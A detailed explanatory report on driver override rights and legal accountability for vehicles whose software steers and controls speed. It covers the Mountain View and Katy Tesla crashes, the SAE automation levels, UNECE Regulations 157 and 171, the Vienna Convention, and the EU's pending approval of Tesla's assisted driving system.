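# Driver override and legal accountability when software steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle

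## What override means and who can be held responsible

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate under software control for long stretches of road. Most still need a human driver to watch the traffic and step in when the software goes wrong. An override is a driver's input to the steering, brake or accelerator that takes priority over the software's command. Many vehicle rules require manufacturers to make overrides possible, and courts and prosecutors often rely on that possibility when they hold the driver responsible for a crash.

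The driver killed in a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 had apparently experienced the same fault in his car at least twice before. His Tesla Model X was travelling south on a highway with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined a cruise control, which held a set speed or a gap to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The highway forks there, and a widening triangle of pavement separates the two branches, with a concrete barrier at its far end. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the sequence of events. About 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer began steering left, towards the triangle. Two seconds later the cruise control no longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating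 from 61.9 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The driver, who had a game running on his phone, neither steered nor braked. The car struck a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 70.8 mph, and he died.

The NTSB found in the car's logs that Autosteer had pulled left at what appeared to be the same spot on two earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back to the right within two seconds. He texted a friend about the second incident. So he knew about the fault and how to override it.

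### Override, deactivation and takeover

If he had also reacted the third time, he could have used any of three controls, each with a different effect on the crash.

Turning the wheel changes the car's path, and braking slows the car. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, even late braking usually makes a crash less violent. The Tesla gained nine miles per hour in its last four seconds, which increased its kinetic energy by about 31%. By a rough calculation, hard braking on dry pavement (about 7 m/s²) would have stopped the car short of the barrier if the driver had started braking within a second and a half of when the acceleration began.

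Pressing the accelerator, by contrast, can cancel a slowdown that the software was about to make, because software that controls speed also does the routine braking. A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows why this matters. A Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street and into a house, killing a person inside. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Tesla system that also needs constant supervision, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph where the limit was 30, giving it over five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. Through traffic had to turn right at the end of that street, so a working system would have needed to slow down. The investigators have not reported whether the software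 was about to slow the car.

The override rules also differ for braking, accelerating and steering. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that the EU and many countries outside it apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving systems. Under it, a driver overrides the system's speed control by braking harder than the system does, and the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. After an accelerator override, the system resumes speed control without a separate action. The driver can override the steering assistance by steering, and the software may keep managing speed. The regulation limits the force needed to override the steering.

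Override therefore differs from deactivation, which means switching the system off, either by a button or as the consequence of an override. UNECE requires that the driver be able to switch the system off at any time, but it also lets a system stay active through an override so long as the driver's input has priority. News coverage of the Katy crash blurred this distinction. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* said that accelerating disabled the system, whereas the NTSB wrote only that the driver overrode it. The distinction matters when investigators read a car's logs, because a system may have switched off one second before impact when the driver braked in alarm, and that record is then little evidence of who was controlling the car a few seconds earlier.

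The override finding establishes that the car followed the driver's pedal input rather than the software. But a pedal sensor records only pressure, so it can't show whether he meant to press the pedal, and he said he had passed out, according to Engadget. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) went further than the finding and took the override to suggest that the software was not to blame. That may turn out to be right, but it is still unclear why his foot was on the pedal or whether the car should have detected a driver in trouble.

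In a takeover on request, an automated driving system starts the handover by issuing a transition demand, a request that the human take over driving. The person has some seconds to respond. If nobody does, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Assisted driving systems also give urgent alerts, usually to drivers who have looked away or let go of the wheel, but those alerts call drivers back to a task that was already theirs. No alert accompanied the swerve at Mountain View, so the driver had to notice it unprompted. Drivers normally have to do this before an override, and it is a large part of what makes overriding hard.

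### The driving task and the SAE levels

Whether a person may wait for a request or has to keep watching depends on how the system divides the work of driving. Engineers call that work the dynamic driving task, which covers all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the vehicle and the road, and working out when to change lanes, turn or signal. The task does not include choosing the destination. It is easy to forget that monitoring is part of the task, because a car that steers and brakes by itself looks as if it is doing everything.

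The standard classification comes from the engineering body SAE International. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems into six levels by who does which part of the driving task and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
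| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System, within set conditions | System | Person, on request |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

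The most important legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. In an early summary by SAE International, the human driver monitors the driving environment at Levels 0 to 2, and the system monitors it at higher levels. This report calls Level 2 systems assisted driving systems and Level 3 to 5 systems automated driving systems. The two can feel identical from the driver's seat. Clubic's *Tesla décroche un feu vert inédit en Europe pour sa conduite autonome* describes the European version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep their eyes on the road. A Level 3 car on the same road would let them look away too. The difference is who has to notice that something is wrong, so a car can drive very well and still be Level 2.

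At Level 3, the human is expected to respond appropriately to a request to intervene, according to the early SAE wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. A Level 4 system must handle the situation even if the human does not respond appropriately.

The levels describe roles, which people do not always fulfill. SAE International says that a driver who stops monitoring the road is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Under this scheme, the man at Mountain View was driving whether or not he was playing a game. The level applies to the feature engaged at the moment rather than to the car, so one vehicle can move between levels in a single trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

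J3016 is a technical standard, not a law, but lawmakers have borrowed heavily from it. UNECE treats assisted driving systems as Level 2 and concludes that the driver always remains responsible for control. In the same introduction, it concedes that as a system improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and may supervise it less closely. It adds that driver monitoring (the sensors and warnings that check hands, eyes or posture) cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind has wandered. Both admissions are in tension with its conclusion about responsibility.

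### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe, an authority must approve a new vehicle model before it can be sold, a process called type approval. The manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle, which the authority or a testing body it designates checks against the rules. The manufacturer must also show that its factory will keep building what was approved. Other EU states normally have to accept the result, according to Automotive World. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, for more than a year and a half before approving it, at first provisionally and only for the Netherlands. EU member states may vote on a wider approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026). Later software changes can also need approval. When Tesla wanted to reduce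 how far the system may exceed speed limits from 50% to 10%, the change went through RDW, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

Under the US system of self-certification, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards but does not approve vehicles. Manufacturers declare that their own products comply, and NHTSA tests a selection afterwards. Manufacturers must also keep their vehicles free of safety defects, whether or not a standard covers the feature. Tesla can therefore send new driving software to American cars without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* argues that self-certification costs less and gets safety technology to market sooner. The NTSB's Mountain View report called NHTSA's oversight of automated vehicles misguided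 because it relied on waiting for problems to occur.

### Four kinds of accountability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things after a crash, and the answers need not agree.

A regulator can refuse or withdraw a maker's approval, or press for a recall, but none of these actions compensates a victim or punishes a driver. Tesla's recall of about 2.03 million vehicles, described in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, is an example. After the Katy crash, NHTSA opened a special investigation.

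Traffic and criminal law covers wrongs against the public, from speeding to homicide. Prosecutors charged the Katy driver with manslaughter. Police and prosecutors have nearly always used these laws against human beings, but California has begun to change that for automated driving systems. According to a legal advisory in the National Law Review, since July 2026 police there can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator when a car breaks a traffic rule with such a system engaged.

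The driver or the vehicle's keeper, the person who owns or runs it, can also be liable under civil law. A victim who sues a driver for negligence has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Some European countries make the keeper pay without proof of fault, so the victim's compensation may not depend on whether anyone could have overridden the software.

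Product liability is a producer's duty to compensate for harm from a defective product, and the tests for a defect vary from place to place. The family of the woman who died in Katy sued both the driver and Tesla. In many American states, a court can divide damages between such defendants by comparative fault, or each one's share of the blame. This is harder at Level 3, because both the driver and the carmaker are exposed to liability if the request to take over comes late and the driver then fails to respond. Some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for that reason, according to the National Law Review advisory.

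### Is the power to override enough?

The rest of this report is about whether a legal power to override gives a person enough control to justify holding that person responsible. This question comes up in all four kinds of accountability.

Responsibility for the Mountain View crash can be argued either way. The driver had accepted an on-screen notice telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He knew the spot, he had overridden the system there before, and six seconds is a long time for someone watching the road. On the other hand, Autosteer detected no steering force from him for about a third of the time Autopilot was active on that trip, and at his speed, behind another car, the system would give its first visual warning only after three minutes without any. The NTSB included both the software's steering and the driver's inattention in its probable cause, and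 named ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. It did not divide the blame, because assigning fault is not its job. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

Who can be held responsible depends heavily on what "control" means. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) contrasts an arrangement in which the driver continuously corrects the automation through the wheel with one in which the driver intervenes only when necessary. The driver has a right to override in both, but in the second has little to do until the moment when safety depends on them. The worry about a mismatch between control and responsibility seems strongest in that second arrangement.

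No single kind of evidence will settle this. Legal texts establish what a driver must be able to do and who answers for a failure, but they don't show that people can carry out those duties. Controlled experiments get closer because researchers can measure takeover time, the interval from a request or hazard to the first effective control input, though volunteers who know they are in a study may be more alert than commuters. Crash data and investigations cover inattention on real roads, but successful overrides rarely come to light. Investigators learned of the two at Mountain View only because the driver later died and they went back through his logs. Court cases show how judges and juries have divided responsibility on particular facts. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites experiments in which people blamed the human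 even when the automation had limited the chance to intervene. Such experiments show how people assign blame, though people may assign it badly.

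## European rules for assisted driving

European law on driver override begins with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was written before cars that could steer themselves were on sale. The convention harmonises traffic rules among its member countries, which include most of Europe but not the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands. The treaty binds governments rather than motorists, so police and courts enforce its duties against drivers through national traffic codes.

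The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to control their vehicles, but it was unclear whether a driver who let software steer was still in control. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 addressed this by adding paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Under that paragraph, a system counts as compatible with the duty of control if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

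The fallback in paragraph 5bis is easy to satisfy, because a system could steer quite badly and still pass if it gives way when the driver turns the wheel. The paragraph also covers only the system. Drivers must still control the vehicle, and the next paragraph of Article 8 still requires them to keep other activities to a minimum. The power to override therefore makes the system lawful but leaves the driver answerable for what the car does. Article 34bis, added later, relaxes the treaty only for automated driving systems.

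### The force and time needed to take back the wheel

UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that the driver be able to override a lane-keeping system with no more than 50 newtons of effort at the steering wheel, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. For a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that is a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 N·m, which most adults can manage with one hand. If manufacturers set the threshold very low, a knee that knocks the wheel could cancel the steering assistance by accident.

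UN Regulation 171 covers more capable assisted driving systems and repeats the 50 N limit. In November 2025 the countries voting on Regulation 79 agreed, by 39 votes to none, that cars whose software steers or changes lanes for long periods without further commands must meet Regulation 171, according to *UN R79* (2025), a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle-rule documents. The EU brought Regulation 171 into its type-approval law from September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

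Lack of time is a bigger obstacle to an override than lack of strength, which is rarely a problem. UNECE Regulation 171 sets limits that affect how much time the driver has. For cars, it generally caps the sideways acceleration from lane-keeping at 3 m/s², and the rate at which that acceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. By a rough calculation, if the software mistakenly swerves at exactly those limits on a straight road, the car moves about 0.8 m sideways in the first second and a full lane's width (3.5 m) within 1.8 seconds. A typical car in the middle of a motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, so the driver has about a second before the car starts to leave its lane.

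UNECE's controllability requirement obliges the manufacturer to design the system so that the driver can safely counter anything it does, including when it fails, with allowance for the driver's reaction time. The original regulation gave no figure for that time, but a revised version, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the official Spanish text, gives one for hands-free driving. Manufacturers must not assume that a driver needs less than one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel, unless they can show that some other strategy keeps the car controllable. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 m in one second. This figure is only a minimum for the manufacturer's calculations, and a driver whose hands are in their lap may well need longer.

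### Brake, accelerator and steering

Regulation 171 exists in three versions, and the driver's rights differ between them. The original took effect in September 2024. The 01 series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no government objected, according to a United Nations notification (2025). *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that a UN committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026. The 02 series would take effect around the turn of the year, after another six-month wait.

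The braking rules changed the most between the first two versions. In both, braking more lightly than the system does not count as an override. This is sensible because a driver resting a foot on the pedal could otherwise weaken the braking already under way. The 01 series keeps the original rule that speed control stays off after a brake override until the driver takes a separate action, but it makes two exceptions. The system may intervene to keep a proper distance from other road users. It may also resume speed control without a separate driver action if the driver's braking reduced speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds.

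That second exception covers even firm braking, since losing 30 km/h in two seconds means an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s². UNECE's definition of an imminent collision covers cases that need 5 m/s² or more. If a driver sees a hazard the software has missed, brakes from 100 to 70 km/h and then releases the brake, the car may speed up again. UNECE requires this acceleration to be gradual and controllable.

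There is still a fair argument for the change. Under the original rule, a driver who braked briefly and forgot to switch speed control back on might expect the car to slow for the next queue, and it wouldn't. Under either version, drivers can be confused about whether they or the system are controlling the speed. The newer version favours drivers who assume the system is still on and disadvantages those who braked because they no longer trusted it.

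The accelerator rule is the same in both versions. The system resumes speed control by itself once the driver eases off the pedal. The clause does not require the manufacturer to check whether the driver meant to press it. In hands-free driving, if acceleration takes the car beyond the system's operating limits, the system must tell the driver to take the wheel. A manufacturer may build in a function that suppresses such acceleration, but the driver must be able to override that too.

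The system may allow small steering corrections by the driver, for instance around a pothole, without disengaging. The 01 series adds a rule that the system must abandon a lane change or other manoeuvre if the driver steers during it, unless the driver is steering the same way or making only a minor correction. This seems to benefit the driver, since a car that resumed a lane change after the driver had steered against it would be hard to predict.

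When a driver switches the whole system off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise, a driver who pressed the off button might still be sharing control with software without knowing it.

### How the system checks that the driver is watching

None of these controls helps a driver who is looking elsewhere, so Regulation 171 also requires driver monitoring. The original text requires the system to track both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver's hands leave the wheel for more than five seconds, the car must prompt the driver to put them back, although it may wait another five seconds if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Autopilot's corresponding limit in the Mountain View crash was three minutes.

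The UNECE rules on where the driver looks set a latest permitted time for each step in a sequence of warnings. The count starts when the driver's gaze leaves the areas relevant to driving, which the manufacturer defines and which may not include the dashboard. After five seconds the system must give an eyes-on request, usually with a sound or vibration. Three seconds later the request must become more intense. Within another five seconds the system must issue a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take over at once. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must begin stopping the car no later than ten seconds after the first intensified request.

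The 01 series shortened the first step for hands-free driving only. The limit stays at five seconds up to 60 km/h and falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The later intervals did not change. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 m every second, which gives these figures:

| Latest moment for each step, at 130 km/h | Original text | 01 series, hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 s (181 m) | 3.5 s (126 m) |
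| Intensified request | 8 s (289 m) | 6.5 s (235 m) |
| Direct control alert | 13 s (469 m) | 11.5 s (415 m) |
| System begins to stop the car | 18 s (650 m) | 16.5 s (596 m) |

A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip steps. If it uses all the time allowed, a car could travel 650 m with nobody watching the road before it begins to stop.

The sequence is good at catching a driver engrossed in a phone, but much less effective against a badly timed glance. In the Mountain View crash, 5.9 seconds passed between the start of the car's swerve and the impact. A driver who looked away just as such a swerve began would get the first request 0.9 seconds before impact under the original text and, at that car's speed, about two seconds before impact under the hands-free rule.

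The 01 series also tightened the rules on driver attention. Under the original text, a driver who had looked away could count as attentive again after looking back for as little as a fifth of a second, although manufacturers needed some strategy for repeated short glances away. Now, if a driver responds to an eyes-on request and then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the system must repeat the request immediately. In hands-free driving, it must also react when the driver's gaze has not moved for a long time, since a fixed stare can mean that the driver is not paying attention.

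Penalties also became stricter. The original text required a lockout for the rest of the trip only after the system had begun to stop the car for an unresponsive driver more than once. The 01 series requires a lockout of at least 30 minutes after one such event, two direct control alerts for prolonged inattention, or three intensified requests within half an hour.

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the system starts

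Under the original text, a car could change lanes only if the driver ordered the manoeuvre or confirmed the system's proposal. The 01 series let the system start manoeuvres by itself, so doing nothing now counts as consent. UNECE requires the system to announce a manoeuvre early enough for the driver to reject it. After a rejection, the system may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. It also may not begin a manoeuvre within seven seconds of an eyes-on request.

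The same amendments let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. However, UNECE allowed the system to start its own manoeuvres only on motorways and only while it required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

The 02 series removes that separation. Systems may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel everywhere else, including in cities, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads. ETSC objects that drivers become less attentive as a system becomes more capable, and that a driver watching the road may still be thinking about something else.

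When the UN working party discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The official who led the drafting replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). That doesn't really answer the question, because the decision to add new uses should depend heavily on how well drivers can supervise the existing ones. The chair said that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway also warned that the additions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, but the working party adopted the draft.

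In May 2026 the working party also forwarded a proposal to extend hands-free driving under the 01 series to "highway-like" roads, with a vote due in November. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level.

The regulation's introduction has kept the driver responsible through all these changes, but the definition of dynamic control has changed. The original definition stated that only the driver is in charge of dynamic control and responsible for it. The 01 series drops those words and keeps only the statement that the system helps without limiting the driver's ability to intervene. This probably changes little in law, because the introduction still places responsibility on the driver and the regulation sets no duties for drivers. But the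 old wording had become hard to reconcile with a car whose software determines when to overtake.

In the introduction, UNECE also accepts that a system may not always comply with traffic rules during manoeuvres, because the rules are complex and vary between countries, but states that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". In law, to deem something true is to treat it as true whether or not it is. Approval therefore depends partly on supervision by future drivers, which the authority cannot test when it examines the car.

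### Emergency braking and speed assistance

Two other kinds of software can slow a car without being asked, and the driver can overrule both.

Automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is close and the driver has apparently failed to respond. UN Regulation 152, which covers it in cars and vans, requires that the driver still be able to interrupt the warning and the braking. The driver may do so by any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or operating the indicator.

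The Katy crash casts doubt on the assumption that a driver who presses the accelerator is aware of what is happening, because the driver in that crash had floored the pedal and said he had passed out. Under the European rule, a manufacturer may let pressing the accelerator cancel emergency braking. Forbidding this override would also be dangerous, since these systems sometimes brake for things that aren't there, and a driver with a lorry close behind needs a quick way to stop the braking.

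The EU's general vehicle safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), also requires that drivers be able to override emergency braking. It makes the system deliberately awkward to switch off by requiring a sequence of actions, and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. An active assisted driving system may not suppress emergency braking.

The same law requires intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the speed limit. Depending on the design, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or gently reduce power. Drivers can override any of these by pressing the accelerator, and they can switch the function off until the next time the car starts. The law expressly prohibits the system from affecting the driver's ability to exceed the prompted speed.

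European legislators left the choice to speed with the driver. Regulation 171 is stricter where the software controls the speed. A driver may set a higher maximum speed or press the accelerator, but the manufacturer may not offer a default offset that makes the car exceed every detected limit. This distinction seems sensible, because a driver who presses the pedal decides to speed on a particular road, whereas one who set an offset last month may not notice that the car is speeding now. The distinction became important when Tesla sought approval in Europe.

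### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026. Tesla changed the system's European name in October after Germany's transport ministry objected, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* (2026).

Regulation 171 alone was not enough for the approval, so RDW combined it with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, as Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* explains. Article 39 allows a country to approve technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The applicant has to show that the technology offers at least equivalent safety and environmental protection, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Until the European Commission authorises the approval, it is provisional and covers only the country that granted it, though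 other countries may choose to recognise it. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

Six days after the decision, ETSC wrote to RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's functions appeared to go beyond even the 02 series, which had not yet been adopted at UN level. The speed offset also appeared to conflict with Regulation 171. Drivers can override the system, however, so it raises little difficulty under the Vienna Convention. Paragraph 5bis accepts a system on that ground even where it departs from the UN rules.

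RDW gave three main reasons for its decision. It had tested the system at length on a test track and on public roads. The driver stays responsible and must always be in control. And the car continuously and strictly monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily lose access to the system. RDW also warned against judging the system by its American record, because European cars run different software with different functions.

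Versions of RDW's statement differ on how safe the system is. In one, RDW calls it safer than other driver assistance systems because of the monitoring. Another, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, describes it as "at least as safe as" the others. The weaker claim is close to the equivalence that Article 39 requires and would be enough for an approval, while the stronger one needs comparative evidence.

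RDW had said that correct use of the system contributes to road safety. ETSC disputed this in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, saying that no public evidence supported the claim and that independent research had found no benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also cited two US investigations of the American version.

The two sides disagree most about the words "correct use". RDW's claim concerns drivers who supervise properly, and it is plausible for them because the driver and the system together should miss less than the driver alone. ETSC's concern is that the system itself makes proper supervision less likely. Strict monitoring strengthens RDW's case, and ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* accepts that monitoring can reduce this effect, but not that it can eliminate it. UNECE admits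 that monitoring can miss a wandering mind, which supports ETSC on this point. Tests with trained drivers could not settle the disagreement, because it depends on how ordinary owners behave after months of trouble-free driving.

Early road data are weak evidence of the system's safety. In June, Dutch officials reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie. Western European countries typically record around five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, or about 0.12 deaths per 24 million kilometres. No fatal crashes was therefore the most likely result even if the system was somewhat more dangerous than ordinary driving.

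Tesla later published a larger figure, reporting that drivers using the system had 4.1 times fewer accidents than those driving manually, over 100 million kilometres in five countries between April and August. Clubic noted that no independent body had audited the data. The comparison would also need to account for where people use the system, because drivers may well take over on difficult streets.

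ETSC argues that crashes involving assisted driving systems should be investigated independently, as aviation incidents are, because a software fault in one car is present in thousands of others. In the United States, manufacturers must report such crashes to a central authority. Europe has no equivalent agency. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, but this leaves the software's maker as the main source of information about its failures. According to ETSC, RDW has said it would contact the authorities of another country that has recognised the approval if a problem arises there.

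### Speeding and the vote in Brussels

Several governments have worried more about speeding than about driver attention. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected Tesla's system in July because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Clubic reports that a Brussels pedestrians' association tested the car on 30 km/h stretches and found that it broke the limit on 55% of them. Countries that had approved the system answered that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law.

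The driver's ability to override the system is a weaker answer to speeding than to an unexpected swerve. The driver can brake, but a system that speeds under an offset is working as designed, so an approving authority that cites the driver's ability to override is relying on people to correct something it could have prohibited. Tesla has since agreed with Germany to a lower cap on the offset, which reduces the highest setting in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h. That is a large improvement, though Regulation 171 as written would not allow a default offset at all.

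Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had recognised the Dutch approval of the system by 12 June. Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland followed, and Italy recognised it on 19 November.

The decision on EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD goes through the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where national experts vote on the Commission's proposals. At its first discussion, on 5 May, the committee extended RDW's presentation from 20 minutes to an hour, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reported the same day that emails between regulators showed marked scepticism about the system and its stated safety benefits. The committee discussed the subject again in June and October without voting. It then moved a meeting planned for 1 December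 to 15 December, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The agenda allots half an hour to the item and, for the first time, includes the words "with possible vote".

Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), but they don't have to vote for it in Brussels. Germany, which has said it supports EU approval, would raise the total to 47.1%. Adding France would bring it to 62.4%, still one country and 2.6 percentage points short. France has said it won't authorise the system in its current form, though it has allowed road tests and its engineers are evaluating two cars. If France didn't vote in favour, adding Spain and Poland,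 which together have about 19% of the population, would be just enough, provided that Germany and the 12 countries all voted in favour.

A rejection would affect countries where people already use the system. The Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and so would the national approvals based on it, TechCentral.ie reports, citing the Danish road authority.

An authorisation would affect more than Tesla. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, Article 40 of the type-approval law would then require the Commission to take steps to adapt the underlying rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee would in effect be making policy in private for every manufacturer. The UN's members would still have to agree to any amendment, but the EU would enter those negotiations with Tesla's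 system already legal on its roads and a duty to argue for rules that fit it.

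## European rules for automated driving

The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but some automated driving systems, unlike Tesla's European system, have none. Since July 2022, Article 34bis of the convention has treated a vehicle as meeting this requirement while it is using an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations for vehicles and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles may operate.

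Paragraph 5bis of Article 8 can allow a system that breaches the UN's technical regulations if the driver is able to override it or switch it off. Article 34bis does not mention override and has no such exception. It applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, so a car might lawfully drive itself as far as a border and need a human driver on the other side. The convention treats the requirement for a driver as met without naming the system, the manufacturer or anyone else as the driver, so governments have to decide in their own law who is legally responsible for a crash.

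A human's priority over the software depends on the technical regulations and decreases as the system does more of the driving.

### Overriding an automated lane keeping system

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) was the first UN regulation for an automated driving system. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, but the amended text allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including failures, and obey the traffic rules. The driver must stay available to take over but doesn't have to supervise.

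Turning the wheel overrides the software's steering once the input passes a threshold (paragraph 6.3.1). The manufacturer sets the threshold and must justify it to the testing body. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, so that an accidental knock doesn't override the steering. The regulation gives no figure for either, whereas assisted driving systems have the 50 N limit.

The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. The system treats drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or directing their head movements mainly towards the driving task. The regulation doesn't specify which way the threshold should move, but presumably a manufacturer would require a harder or longer pull from someone who is looking at a phone. In an assisted driving system, inattention leads to warnings and eventually a lockout. Here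 it can also make the system harder to override, so whether a given pull on the wheel works may depend on what a camera detects.

A driver who brakes harder than the system, or who holds the car at a standstill, always overrides its speed control (6.3.2). The accelerator only "may" override it, and pressing the pedal must not cause the system to stop meeting the regulation's requirements (6.3.3). The regulation gives no reason for the difference, but it is probably to protect safety margins. The system has to keep a minimum gap to the car ahead, for instance 1.6 seconds or about 27 m at 60 km/h, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary obstacle. Extra acceleration reduces those margins, while extra braking usually widens them, though it may surprise the driver behind. If the accelerator always had priority, the software could end up steering a car that was going too fast to stop in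 time.

An override doesn't necessarily switch the system off. That depends mostly on whether the driver is holding the wheel:

| Driver's action | Effect on the software's control | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers past the threshold | Overrides the steering, unless the system suppresses the input | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides speed control | Only if the driver is also holding the wheel |
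| Presses the accelerator | May override speed control | Only if it does override and the driver is holding the wheel |
| Uses the indicator | None | No |
| Uses the off switch | Ends it | Yes, if the driver has control of the steering |

Pressing either pedal or using the indicator also starts a transition demand at once, provided the input is firm enough to look deliberate. These rules ensure that either the driver or the software is always steering. If a driver brakes hard with both hands off the wheel, the car slows down, but the software keeps steering and asks them to take over. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. For the same reason that the software keeps steering during braking, the car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off, perhaps by having the switch on the wheel.

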